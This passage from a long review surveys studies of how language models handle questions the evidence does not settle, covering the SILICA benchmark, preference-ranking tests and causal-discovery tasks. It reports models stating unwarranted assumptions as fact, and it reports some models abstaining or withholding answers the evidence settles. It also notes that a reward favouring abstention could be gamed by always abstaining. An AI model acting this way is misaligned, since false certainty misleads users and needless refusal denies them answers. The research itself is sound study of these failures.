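Xu and Guan first tested eight small and medium-sized open models on 1,536 prompts in 192 complete groups. The prompts described the whole procedure, which was to list the languages, filter them and compare their answers, but the models were instructed to reason silently and output only the result. Four models did not produce the required format often enough for their results to count. The other four belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and have 3 to 32 billion parameters (3B to 32B).

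The 7B model answered every query. The 3B model answered 99.5% of the settled queries and 99.7% of the unsettled ones. The 14B model answered 44.3% and 45.3%, and the 32B model answered 3.0% and 2.5%. Across all eight models, the decision signal stayed between −0.010 and +0.017. A larger run of the 14B model on all 12,288 prompts gave a signal of −0.001.

The 32B model was less likely than the 7B model to give a definite answer, but whether it abstained had almost nothing to do with the evidence. It gave a definite answer to just 2.5% of the underdetermined queries, so the false certainty rate alone would make the problem look almost solved. Balanced joint accuracy also rose, from 0.249 at 7B to 0.495 at 32B, but always abstaining would have scored 0.500.

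The 32B model's reluctance to answer varied with how the task was presented. When Xu and Guan reworded the task in several ways, the model's answer recall ranged from 1.0% to 84.5%, and was highest when it could write out its working in a scratchpad before replying. Its signal never exceeded +0.013 in any version. Telling the models to use the rule's condition directly instead of listing all 256 languages did not help either.

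### What a reasoning trace changed

Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that Alibaba trained to reason, did far better when Xu and Guan let it write a reasoning trace. They then tested the same model without the trace, and a small reasoning model with and without one.

| Model | Working before the reply | Decision signal | Right when answering a settled query | Balanced joint accuracy | Complete groups, of 192 |
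|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 0.000 | 50% | 0.249 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | −0.010 | 50% | 0.376 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | scratchpad | −0.007 | 50% | 0.307 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | +0.005 | 52% | 0.495 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | scratchpad | +0.009 | 49% | 0.264 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | none | −0.001 | 45% | 0.224 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | reasoning trace | +0.029 | 45% | 0.279 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | none | −0.005 | 49% | 0.408 | 0 |
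| Qwen3-235B | reasoning trace | +0.431 | 88% | 0.671 | 11 |
| Always abstaining | | 0 | | 0.500 | 0 |

Without its trace, the 235B model was no better at deciding when to answer than the small ones, so size alone does not explain its success. Writing at length was not enough either, since the 1.7B model averaged 3,868 tokens (words or pieces of words) per prompt, compared with 5,427 for the 235B model, and gained almost nothing. The two Qwen2.5 models with a scratchpad wrote only 700 to 830 tokens and had no special training in reasoning. The results fit the idea that a model needs both a trace and enough ability to use it, but without a reasoning model between 1.7B and 235B, we can't tell where the change happens.

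Even in the successful run, judging by its scores, the model gave definite answers to about 29% of the underdetermined queries, compared with about 72% of the settled ones. The model did distinguish between the two, but a false certainty rate of 29% would be a serious problem in most uses.

The 11 complete groups are weaker evidence than they appear, because about eight would have been complete if the model's correct replies, at these rates, had been scattered at random among the prompts. Similarly, the model took the right action on both queries in 51.8% of pairs, and independent decisions at the same rates would have given 51.2%, so its success on one query told us almost nothing about its success on the other. Both queries in a pair depend on the same rule and the same facts, so a model that worked out the condition correctly for some sets of facts and failed on others should have got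 both right more often than that.

### How much the silent failures show

When the models that replied without working through the problem answered a query that the evidence did settle, they were right about half the time, which is what guessing between two values gives. A model that cannot apply the rule has no way to tell which queries the rule settles, so these results don't show that the models understood the evidence and ignored the gap in it.

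Xu and Guan argue that the models did not simply lack computing power. Following the instructions literally takes a median of 5,632 logical operations, but choosing between answering and abstaining needs at most four, applied to three values that can be read off the prompt. This is a fair point about the minimum, but it probably understates the difficulty, because no prompt gives the four-operation version. The model has to extract it from a rule with a median of 22 operators, inside a message of more than 6,000 characters in the worked example.

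*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) reports a similar failure in a different task, where a model has to decide whether widening its set of hypotheses is worth it. Models of up to 32 billion parameters took the gain from widening into account when the prompt stated it. When they had to infer the gain from the history of earlier rounds, they made practically the same decision whatever the history contained. Letting one model, Qwen 3 8B, reason first barely changed this. In both studies, the models failed to infer from the evidence the fact their decision depended on.

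### Stronger models and other tasks

SILICA is artificial by design. Its languages are tiny, the prompt states the full hypothesis class, and all the rules are variations on the same switch. A perfect score would not show that a model can come up with a hypothesis class on its own. Xu and Guan make no claims about real translation or about questions that are vague in ordinary ways.

The SILICA tests also covered only open models, and the 235B model ran in a compressed form that may have lowered its score. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published SILICA results for the strongest current models. Two related studies suggest that these models would do considerably better than Qwen2.5.

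*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) uses hidden arithmetic rules instead of languages. Suppose a rule multiplies two numbers by unknown weights and adds the results, and the input (1, 1) gives 3. The input (2, 2) must then give 6, but the example does not determine the output for (1, 0). To get credit for saying so, a model has to name two sets of weights that fit the example but give different outputs for (1, 0), such as 0 and 3, which give 0, and 1 and 2, which give 1. SILICA does not require models to justify abstaining this way, so a model can earn credit there even when it has no good reason to abstain.

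The actual items used three to five weights and arithmetic with remainders. Qwen3 14B, with a large reasoning budget, solved all 12. The other eight models tested, most of them older or smaller than the best available, solved between one and seven. Alpay and Alakkad left out the most advanced models because those models solved everything, but they report no scores for them. Twelve items is a small sample, but Qwen3 14B's result suggests that a reasoning model far smaller than 235B can handle this kind of logic.

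*Benchmarking large language models for parameter-level structural identifiability classification* (Jang, Candan and Chowell, 2026) tested stronger models on equations that researchers use to describe epidemics. The task was to identify which unknown quantities perfect data would determine. For example, reported cases alone may not distinguish a large outbreak with little reporting from a smaller one with more. The benchmark has 696 such quantities, and formal mathematical analysis supplied the correct classification of each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant classified 88.7% of them correctly, and a version that reasoned at medium length classified 88.1% correctly. Calling every quantity fully determined would have scored 68.5%, because 477 of the 696 are.

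The models had the most trouble with quantities that the data narrow to a few separate values but not to one. Among the models that completed every run, the best recognized only 42% of these, though the set contained just 25. Accuracy also fell as the number of unknowns rose. Jang and colleagues conclude that such models can flag cases for formal analysis but should not certify that a whole set of equations is identifiable.

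### Using SILICA for training

Because a program can score every reply, SILICA could supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Xu and Guan provide rewards for correct format, correct decisions and correct answers, but they report no training run. In their tests, Qwen3.5-2B answered every query even when it sampled its words at random instead of always choosing the most likely ones, so GRPO would have had no abstention to reward. A model like this would first need examples of abstaining.

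The other difficulty is that always abstaining earns more than always answering. If each correct reply earns one point, a model that always abstains averages 0.5 points per prompt, compared with 0.25 for one that always answers. Training could thus produce a model that behaves like Qwen2.5-32B and has learned nothing about evidence. Xu and Guan's scorer can instead give a reward only when a model gets every prompt in a group of four or eight right, so both constant strategies earn nothing. But of the models they tested, only Qwen3-235B with its trace completed any group of eight, so most models would rarely receive that reward.

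## Preference rankings that do not imply an answer

An assistant that orders meals or buys goods for someone usually knows only some of that person's preferences, which settle some choices and leave others open. If the known preferences form a ranking, a program can check which choices they settle, as Xu and Guan's program does for invented languages. In August 2026, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang published a test of this kind. They gave four models randomly generated preference lists and asked 30 questions of each type. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its openly available OSS-120B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three companies have since released newer models.

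### What a ranking implies

Suppose a diner prefers pizza to sushi, sushi to curry, and pizza to tacos. If preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, the diner must also prefer pizza to curry. Three complete rankings fit these preferences. Pizza comes first in each, sushi comes before curry, and tacos can go before, between or after those two. All three rankings put pizza above curry, so that answer is identifiable. Two put sushi above tacos and one puts tacos above sushi, so that comparison is underdetermined. In general, pairwise preferences settle a comparison only if a chain of them leads from one item to the other.

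Even a complete ranking of individual items can leave open which of two bundles is better. Suppose the diner ranks pizza first, then sushi, curry and tacos. The diner should prefer pizza and curry to sushi and tacos, because pizza ranks above sushi and curry ranks above tacos. But the ranking does not settle the choice between pizza with tacos and sushi with curry. If the dishes are worth 10, 4, 3 and 1 points to the diner, pizza with tacos is better, by 11 points to 7. If they are worth 10, 9, 8 and 1, sushi with curry is better, by 17 points to 11.

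Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2013), in *Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences*, prove that if we can pair every item in one bundle with a different item in the other that is at least as good, the second bundle is worth at least as much under every set of values that fits the ranking. They also prove that if no such pairing exists, some set of values that fits the ranking makes the second bundle worth less. Both results assume that a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values. Someone who hates eating pizza with curry might reject even the first comparison, so the hypothesis class matters here too.

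### Choosing by the best item

With lists of 50 items, when the ranking settled which bundle was preferred, the models scored 100% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and list type and 85% in the other. When a complete ranking did not settle the question, GPT-5.2 said so 17% of the time and the other three models never did. On lists with ties or missing items, no model said so more than 20% of the time, although those prompts told it to reply "Can't decide" if there was no preference. Thirty questions is a small sample, but a score of zero is still hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 11%.

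Instead, the models chose the bundle that contained the highest-ranked item. At least 80% of replies followed this rule in every combination. *Competitive Equilibrium with Generic Budgets* (2019) explains that people who really choose this way are a special case of people who value a bundle at the sum of its items' values. The rule is therefore an assumption that the ranking does not justify. It gives the wrong answer for the diner who values the dishes at 10, 9, 8 and 1. Hosseini and colleagues also had the models choose between one fairly high-ranked item and a bundle of lower-ranked ones, sometimes more than 20 of them. All four models chose the single item every time.

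With a person's favorite dishes described in ordinary sentences instead of notation, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B still abstained on at most 2% of 60 underdetermined comparisons, and they got all the settled ones right. The notation therefore does not explain the failure to abstain. Random variation does not explain it either, because Claude and OSS-120B abstained on none of 60 comparisons even at the setting that makes replies least random.

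A silent default like this is a form of confabulation. The user can't tell "pizza and tacos" from an answer that follows from the ranking, because both are presented the same way. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that missing information leaves no trace in a request, unlike ambiguity, where the request contains the competing readings. An assumption made early in a conversation affects every later reply. In the tests of *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), models also assumed that a question concerned the US rather than the UK, or a film rather than a radio program, and guessed which variable belonged on which axis of a chart.

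### Is a default assumption a helpful reply?

Many people would be happy with the reply "pizza and tacos, assuming your favorite dish matters most", because it gives them something to act on and lets them correct the assumption. Hosseini and colleagues therefore rescored the underdetermined bundle comparisons, giving credit for answers that stated their assumption. Gemini's score rose from 10% to 23%, Claude's from 3% to 20% and GPT-5.2's from 17% to 20%, while OSS-120B stayed at zero. The models rarely stated their assumption, and between 70% and 100% of each model's replies applied the best-item rule without mentioning it.

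*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested agents that research a topic and write a report. Most often they did not notice that a request lacked key information. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead, but this did not reliably produce better answers.

The case for defaults is stronger in another part of Hosseini and colleagues' test. They removed the lowest-ranked items from complete lists, then asked the models how many people preferred one item to another. If someone listed pizza but not curry, the models often counted that person as preferring pizza. With lists of 50 items, this assumption explains 89% of Gemini's wrong counts and 83% of GPT-5.2's. Hosseini and colleagues call it unwarranted, but their own matching problems follow the standard convention that people find unlisted items unacceptable, and under that convention the models' reading is correct.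 These errors are therefore weak evidence of confabulation.

When two items are both missing from a list, no such convention determines their order. The researchers asked the models to rank four items, two of them unlisted, and to leave out the unlisted ones. Claude, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B never did this correctly at any list length, and Gemini did so at most 20% of the time. The models usually ranked all four, sometimes by putting the unlisted items in alphabetical order.

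### Opposite errors with partial orders

Hosseini and colleagues also gave the models sets of pairwise preferences among 100 items. A model had to find a chain linking two items or recognize that none existed. The table shows the results with 150 stated preferences, where answering the settled questions required a chain of length nine. In the last two columns, the questions were multiple choice, with the option "not enough information".

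| | Settled, free reply | Underdetermined, free reply | Settled, with option | Underdetermined, with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 97% | 10% | 100% |
| OSS-120B | 23% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

In free replies, Claude found every chain but chose an item even when there was no chain. In 87% of those cases, it compared how many items each of the two items beat or lost to. This may well be a sensible guess, since an item that beats many others probably ranks high, but it does not settle the comparison. Gemini made the same kind of guess in 30% of its errors and assumed the user had made a typo in another 30%. In the remaining 40%, it acknowledged that no chain existed and chose an item anyway.

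GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B made the opposite error. They stopped searching too early and reported that the information was insufficient when it was not. As with Qwen2.5-32B on SILICA, GPT-5.2's high score on underdetermined questions (97%) is misleading without its score on settled ones (17%). But both models could tell the two kinds of question apart when the search was easier, scoring 100% on each with only 50 stated preferences. With 150, GPT-5.2 still found every chain of length three and 80% of those of length five.

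*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) draws the same distinction in formal logic. It separates cases where the premises leave the answer unknown from cases where a model answers "unknown" even though the premises settle the question. Stronger models still make this error, though at a low rate. In *QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort labeled 5.7% of false conclusions "unknown".

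### Offering a way to abstain

With the "not enough information" option, all four models scored 100% on underdetermined pairs, but Claude's accuracy on settled pairs fell from 100% to 33%. Averaged over both kinds of question, Gemini's accuracy rose from 75% to 100% and Claude's from 50% to about 67%. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B did not improve, because the option only encouraged a reply they already gave too often.

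A lighter hint worked well when reading the list was enough to reveal the gap. In a run without any hint, all four models failed every question about an item missing from the list. When the prompt asked for an answer "if known", Gemini got at least half of these questions right with lists of 50 items, and the others got 87% or more.

Bundle comparisons were harder to fix. Hosseini and colleagues tried the multiple-choice option, a general caution that preferences may not imply an answer, a specific caution that described the problem, and worked examples that ended in "cannot be determined". Each cell below shows accuracy on settled comparisons, followed by accuracy on underdetermined ones.

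| Prompt | GPT-5.2 | OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| "Not enough information" option | 97% / 0% | 83% / 37% |
| General caution | 43% / 80% | 73% / 63% |
| Specific caution | 73% / 27% | 27% / 93% |
| Worked examples | 93% / 10% | 97% / 83% |

The study concludes that prompting only replaces one kind of error with another. That is mostly right for GPT-5.2, whose average never rose above 62%, but it understates how much worked examples helped OSS-120B. They raised its average from 50% to 90%, though the model then missed about one settled question in 30. However, the skill did not carry over between kinds of gap. OSS-120B got none of the questions about missing items right after examples about bundles, compared with 83% after examples about missing items. Someone writing a prompt would need to know in advance what kind of gap to expect.

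An explicit option can also reduce accuracy in other tasks. Adding "none of the above" to questions about bird photographs, with the right answer still on the list, lowered one small model's accuracy from 61.4% to 55.7% in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026).

Newer models differ widely in how often they use such an option. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, questions about Arctic science with the option "I abstain from answering". When the correct answer was among the options, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 points at most. These questions test knowledge rather than inference from a ranking, so the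 newer models may still do better on bundles.

### When no solution exists

A problem can also have no solution even when the information is complete. Suppose two doctors must be matched with two hospitals, and all four are indifferent between their options. A matching is "super stable" if no doctor and hospital that are not matched to each other would both find the other at least as good as their assigned partner. Because everyone is indifferent, any unmatched pair violates this condition, so neither of the two possible matchings is super stable. The only correct answer is therefore that no solution exists, and a model should say so instead of abstaining, just as it should correct the shopper's question about the six oranges.

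Hosseini and colleagues gave the models solvable and unsolvable problems of this kind and allowed an empty answer. With ten participants on each side, GPT-5.2 solved 87% of the solvable super-stability problems and recognized about two thirds of the unsolvable ones. With 30 on each side, it recognized 97% of the unsolvable problems, but only because it gave up more often. It solved none of the solvable problems and returned no usable matching for 93% of them.

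Permission to return an empty answer made a large difference. Without it, in 180 attempts at three types of unsolvable problem, GPT-5.2 never explicitly reported that no solution existed. When the models instead had to pick a solution from a list that included "none of the above", no model chose that option if the list contained a valid solution. If the list contained no valid solution, Claude chose "none of the above" 3% of the time and the other models chose it 56% to 61% of the time.

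Running code helped models recognize unsolvable problems but not underdetermined preferences. On a house-trading problem with 30 participants, GPT-5.2 solved 90% of solvable cases with code, up from 10% without it, and recognized 70% of unsolvable cases, up from none. The code test had only ten cases of each kind. The programs often explicitly checked whether a solution existed. For preference questions, code eliminated the mistakes that long lists had caused, but the models' programs did not check whether the ranking settled the comparison. The models built the best-item rule into the programs, and every answer to an underdetermined bundle comparison was wrong.

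## Data that fit several causal explanations

Causal questions often pose an identification problem, in which different causal explanations can produce exactly the same correlations, so more data of the same kind cannot show which is correct. Suppose a survey finds that people who exercise more sleep better, and that those who sleep better are in a better mood. Exercise may improve sleep, which improves mood. Or a good mood may help people sleep, and the sleep may give them the energy to exercise. Good sleep may also lead to both exercise and a good mood.

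Researchers draw such explanations as graphs, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. With X for exercise, Y for sleep and Z for mood, the three explanations are the chain X→Y→Z, its reverse X←Y←Z, and the fork X←Y→Z. In a fourth graph, the collider X→Y←Z, exercise and mood both improve sleep but are unrelated to each other. The table gives changes in standard deviations and assumes linear relationships, with a correlation of 0.6 between exercise and sleep and 0.5 between sleep and mood.

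| | X→Y→Z | X←Y←Z | X←Y→Z | X→Y←Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of X and Z | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Correlation of X and Z, given Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.43 |
| Does X affect Z? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Effect of raising X by 1 | Y +0.6, Z +0.3 | none | none | Y +0.6 |
| Effect of raising Y by 1 | Z +0.5 | X +0.6 | X +0.6, Z +0.5 | none |

The first three graphs all imply that exercise and mood are correlated (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30) and that the correlation disappears among people who sleep equally well. The collider, in which exercise and mood both improve sleep, implies that they are uncorrelated overall but correlated among people who sleep equally well. For example, someone who sleeps well despite little exercise is probably in a good mood.

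The survey data can therefore rule out the collider but can't distinguish the other three graphs, which statisticians call Markov equivalent because they imply the same independences. X and Z are independent given Y in all three, so the data settle that question, but whether X affects Z is underdetermined because it does so only in the chain.

Two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not directly linked. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) describes how researchers summarize a class of equivalent graphs in one graph. It shows an arrow where the direction is the same in every member of the class and a plain line where it is not. For the survey, this graph would be X–Y–Z, with no arrows.

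*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) points out that no statistical test on the observations can single out one causal model from others in the same equivalence class. With a modest sample, several classes may fit the data. *On inferential equivalence classes of causal models* (Edgar and Battey, 2026) therefore proposes reporting a confidence set of causal models, much as Hansen and colleagues do for forecasting models.

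Interventions can help distinguish these graphs. If researchers randomly assign people to exercise more, no other variable in the survey determines how much those people exercise. If their mood then improves, that supports the chain. If their mood doesn't change, exercise does not affect it, but the result fits both the reverse chain and the fork. Changing people's sleep instead would distinguish all three graphs at once, as the last row of the table shows.

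These conclusions assume that no unmeasured factor affects two of the variables. If stress reduces both exercise and sleep, and sleep affects mood, the survey would show the same independences even if exercise had no effect on sleep or mood. Assigning exercise at random would still show whether it affects mood.

### Do models list every explanation?

Corr2Cause, a 2023 benchmark, gives models a set of correlations among a few variables and tests whether they can tell if a causal claim holds in every causal graph that fits. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, recount that 17 models performed close to chance and that GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model reached 92. But fine-tuned models performed much worse when the variables were renamed, so they had probably learned patterns in the wording instead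 of the logic.

In a later benchmark, *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the three-variable case on data. They generated five data sets from a chain and asked ten models about the causal structure. For full credit, a model had to test the relevant independences, list only the chain, its reverse and the fork, and explain that the data cannot distinguish between them. A model earned partial credit for recognizing only part of this, and none if it presented a single graph as definitive.

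On equivalent graphs, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 33.1% of the points when it worked from the raw data and 31.6% when it could write code to analyze them. The average for all ten models was 17.9% from the raw data and 15.6% with code. On another problem in the benchmark, Simpson's paradox (a trend that reverses within subgroups), code raised the average from 30.6% to 40.8%, so trouble with calculation probably doesn't explain the low scores on equivalent graphs.

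The scores are imprecise, however. GPT-4o graded the replies, and on questions about causal structure its grades differed from human statisticians' grades by an average of 15% of the maximum score, which is nearly as large as the average score. Replies could also earn partial credit, so we can't conclude that o4-mini named all three graphs a third of the time.

Models have even more trouble listing the explanations when many fit the data. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) asked models for every hypothesis that fit a set of observations, and in one task the hypotheses were causal graphs. As the number of fitting hypotheses grew, the ones that models gave could remain valid, but the models repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of the total.

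Newer models read causal graphs almost perfectly but still have trouble recognizing when a graph does not determine an effect. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave twelve models invented stories with data and asked them to estimate an effect, or to abstain if the story and data did not determine it. All twelve recovered the graph the story described. Even models that correctly answered nearly every identifiable question abstained on only about half of the unidentifiable ones.

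The most common reasoning error was claiming that the graph identified an effect when it did not, usually because the graph contained an "instrument". In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability, which nobody measures, affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is an instrument because it affects erosion only through irrigation. Comparing farms with large and small subsidies gives the average effect of irrigation if that effect is the same on every farm, but the graph doesn't imply that it is. A model that makes this assumption without stating it is confabulating, even if its calculation is correct.

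GPT-6 Astra did best on these decisions. On an exam modeled on real research data, it passed 96% of the tasks that had a simple right or wrong result, including those where the right reply was to abstain. On a harder exam, it passed 90% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 85%. The best current models can therefore often recognize an unidentifiable effect when a story supplies the causal graph, which is a different task from finding the graph from data.

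### Committing to too many arrows or too few

Deb and colleagues tested that task on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model received a small data set on four to seven variables with uninformative names and could intervene on a limited number of them. It then submitted a graph, in which it could abstain on the direction of any individual link by leaving out the arrow.

For comparison, the researchers ran PC, a classical algorithm that tests variables for independence and draws the arrows those tests determine, together with a simple rule for choosing interventions. They also generated random graphs without using the data. Precision is the share of submitted arrows that were right, recall is the share of true arrows found, and directed F1 combines the two.

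| With interventions | Precision | Recall | Directed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC with a simple intervention rule | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% |
| Random graph | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% |

Deb and colleagues conclude that PC draws too few arrows and that language models draw too many. The language models' arrows were right only about as often as those in random graphs. Random graphs do fairly well here because the true graphs have many links, and the researchers plan to change this. The test also covered only 48 graphs and two models, neither among the newest.

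F1 is a poor measure of whether a model recognizes an open question because it favors guessing, as a scoring rule with no penalty for errors does. Without interventions, Sonnet scored 36.1% and PC only 13.6%, although 61% of Sonnet's arrows were wrong and only 17% of PC's were. PC scored low because it left most directions open, and directed F1 gives no credit for that even when the data cannot settle the direction.

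Telling the models to be careful probably made them too cautious. In a small additional test, Deb and colleagues gave them only correlations and standard deviations and asked them to withhold causal directions when uncertain. Both models withheld every direction. The PC algorithm also relies on correlations, and most of the few arrows it drew were correct, so the data probably did settle some of the directions that the models withheld.

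### Research agents that stop at one explanation

When several explanations fit the data, an agent that runs its own experiments can report this and also look for evidence that distinguishes between them. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined how agents handle such evidence. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight fields, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions in a solution.

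The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the agents' written reasoning as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, and link related steps. In 68% of the records, the agent gathered a result and went on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing an experiment to test it. It revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%, and used several independent tests to evaluate one hypothesis in 7%. On 25 records that people also labeled, Claude agreed with them 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the people agreed with each other.

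Some of these rates are hard to interpret. An agent whose first hypothesis was right may never have seen contrary evidence, but it still counts among the 74% that did not revise. Agents also ignored results most often in routine procedures (82%), where an unused result may do little harm. But the rate of ignored results was still 60% on tasks that required testing hypotheses, and 63% of the records from those tasks contained an untested claim.

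Better instructions or tools are unlikely to solve this on their own. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the software around the model accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, while the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%. On the harder tasks, showing an agent the steps of a successful run improved its results only when it saw nearly all of them. The researchers conclude that developers need to train the reasoning itself.

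To judge whether an agent ignored important evidence, we need to know which results could have distinguished between its hypotheses. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built simulated organisms that let them calculate this. Each organism has 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. A hidden fault fixes a gene at high or low activity, or leaves a signal permanently on. The agent runs experiments and commits to a diagnosis before trying to restore the healthy traits.

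All seven models repaired organisms more often than they diagnosed them correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but scored 55% and 35% on diagnosis. A repair can succeed despite a wrong diagnosis because changing a gene further along the network can compensate for the fault. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis was right, and rewarding an agent only for repairs would not teach it to find the cause.

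Missing evidence explains few of the errors. Of the 60 organisms in the full study, only seven had a rival fault that no available experiment could distinguish from the true one. In 14, only the true fault fit the initial observations, and in the other 39, experiments could settle the question. Agents ran at least one distinguishing experiment in 91% of the relevant sessions, but reached the correct diagnosis in only 30% of those. They seldom looked for such experiments deliberately. Of the experiments they ran, 24.1% could separate the true fault from a rival, compared with 19.2% of experiments chosen at random.

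In one session, an agent tested a gene called G008 three times. All three results fit the true fault better than a fault in G008, though none was decisive. Fourteen experiments later, the agent diagnosed a fault in G008 anyway, and its repair worked.

Gogleva and colleagues then looked for where the reasoning failed. They showed models two possible faults, the predicted result of each, and an observation that decided between them. Six of the seven models always chose correctly. Given a full experimental record and the predictions, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. Without the predictions, accuracy fell to 51% to 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could compare predictions with results, but they had trouble working out what each hypothesis predicted.

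The models also had trouble recognizing when a result did not settle which fault was responsible. In 43 cases, the two faults' predictions differed by at most 0.03, and the models were told that deviations of about 0.05 were common. They could answer "undetermined" but did so only 30% to 53% of the time. They usually picked whichever fault had the slightly closer prediction.

This is more direct evidence of false certainty than the diagnosis scores are, because the main task required one definite diagnosis. An agent that recognized a tie in one of the seven unresolvable organisms could not report it.

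### One story for many mechanisms

McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that language models make this kind of error especially easy to miss. Scientists rarely observe a mechanism directly, so they must infer it from traces such as symptoms or visible traits, but many mechanisms can produce the same traces. McCormick calls it "narrative collapse" when one fluent explanation, or a polished list of factors, is presented as though it were the only explanation that fit.

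When data fit several causal explanations, listing them isn't necessarily enough. The list also has to show which ones exclude each other, what each one assumes, and what evidence would distinguish them. Conversation can make this harder, because a model that adopts one explanation early may elaborate on it in later replies instead of reopening the question.

Eloquence cannot establish which causal explanation is correct when several fit the data, for the reason Xu and Guan give about two hypotheses that fit the same evidence. McCormick shows that if two mechanisms produce the same data but give different answers to a question, any method that gives a single answer must be wrong at least half the time under at least one of them, because its chances of giving the two answers add up to at most 1.

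For example, Gregor Mendel crossed round yellow peas with wrinkled green ones, and then crossed the offspring with each other. The next generation had round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. Mendel's theory of inheritance predicts this ratio, but so does a rule that doesn't depend on the parents and makes each pea round with probability 3/4 and, independently, yellow with probability 3/4. Under that rule, the chance of a round yellow pea is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16.

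Another cross separates the two explanations. If a breeder crosses the first-generation hybrids with wrinkled green plants, Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, while the coin explanation still predicts 9:3:3:1. McCormick also trained small neural networks on simulated peas and found that the best ones disagreed about this cross much less when their training data included it. That result is unsurprising, and these networks are not language models. McCormick accepts that it is an empirical question how often language models collapse explanations. Du and colleagues report low scores, which suggest that language models did this often in 2025.

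McCormick proposes a standard for reports that is similar to the one for statistical models, except that a report must also name at least one result that would refute the claimed mechanism.

### When background knowledge can break a tie

Scientists can use background knowledge to rule out some explanations. If the survey recorded exercise in the morning, sleep that night and mood the next day, the reverse chain and the fork are impossible, because sleep cannot affect exercise that happened earlier. If there are also no hidden common causes, only the chain remains, and choosing it is good reasoning.

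Weaker knowledge can also justify a preference. Suppose we have no information about timing, but before seeing the survey we give the chain a probability of 80%, and the reverse chain and the fork 10% each. All three predict the data equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves these probabilities unchanged however many people respond. We can then reasonably believe that exercise probably improves mood, but it would be wrong to say that the survey showed this, because we preferred the chain only because of what we believed beforehand.

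Choosing the simplest explanation also relies on an assumption, and McCormick wants a report to say which alternatives would survive without it.

Language models have useful background knowledge. Du and colleagues cite research in which models inferred causal relationships from variable names alone, better than traditional statistical methods did. But their own experiment shows that models can rely on such knowledge even when the evidence contradicts it. They gave three models data that settled whether a drink was good or bad for health, and called the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged it by its name in all four combinations of name and data, including the two in which the data showed the opposite. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time.

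Background knowledge cannot excuse the failures in Gogleva and colleagues' study either, because the genes had invented names and the prompt told agents to ignore what they knew about biology.

Background knowledge can also be wrong. In the nineteenth century, many people blamed epidemics on bad air. Foul-smelling districts had more disease, and cleaning them often improved health, but germs in the dirt and water would explain both facts equally well. McCormick recounts that resolving the question took new kinds of evidence, such as laboratory cultures and comparisons of water sources.

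A model can use background knowledge to choose between explanations that fit the data equally well, if it keeps that knowledge separate from the data. For the survey without dates, it might write: "These data fit three explanations, and exercise improves mood in only one of them. I think that one is the most likely, based on general knowledge about exercise rather than this survey. Randomly assigning people to exercise or not would test it."

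## Mathematics problems with a missing premise

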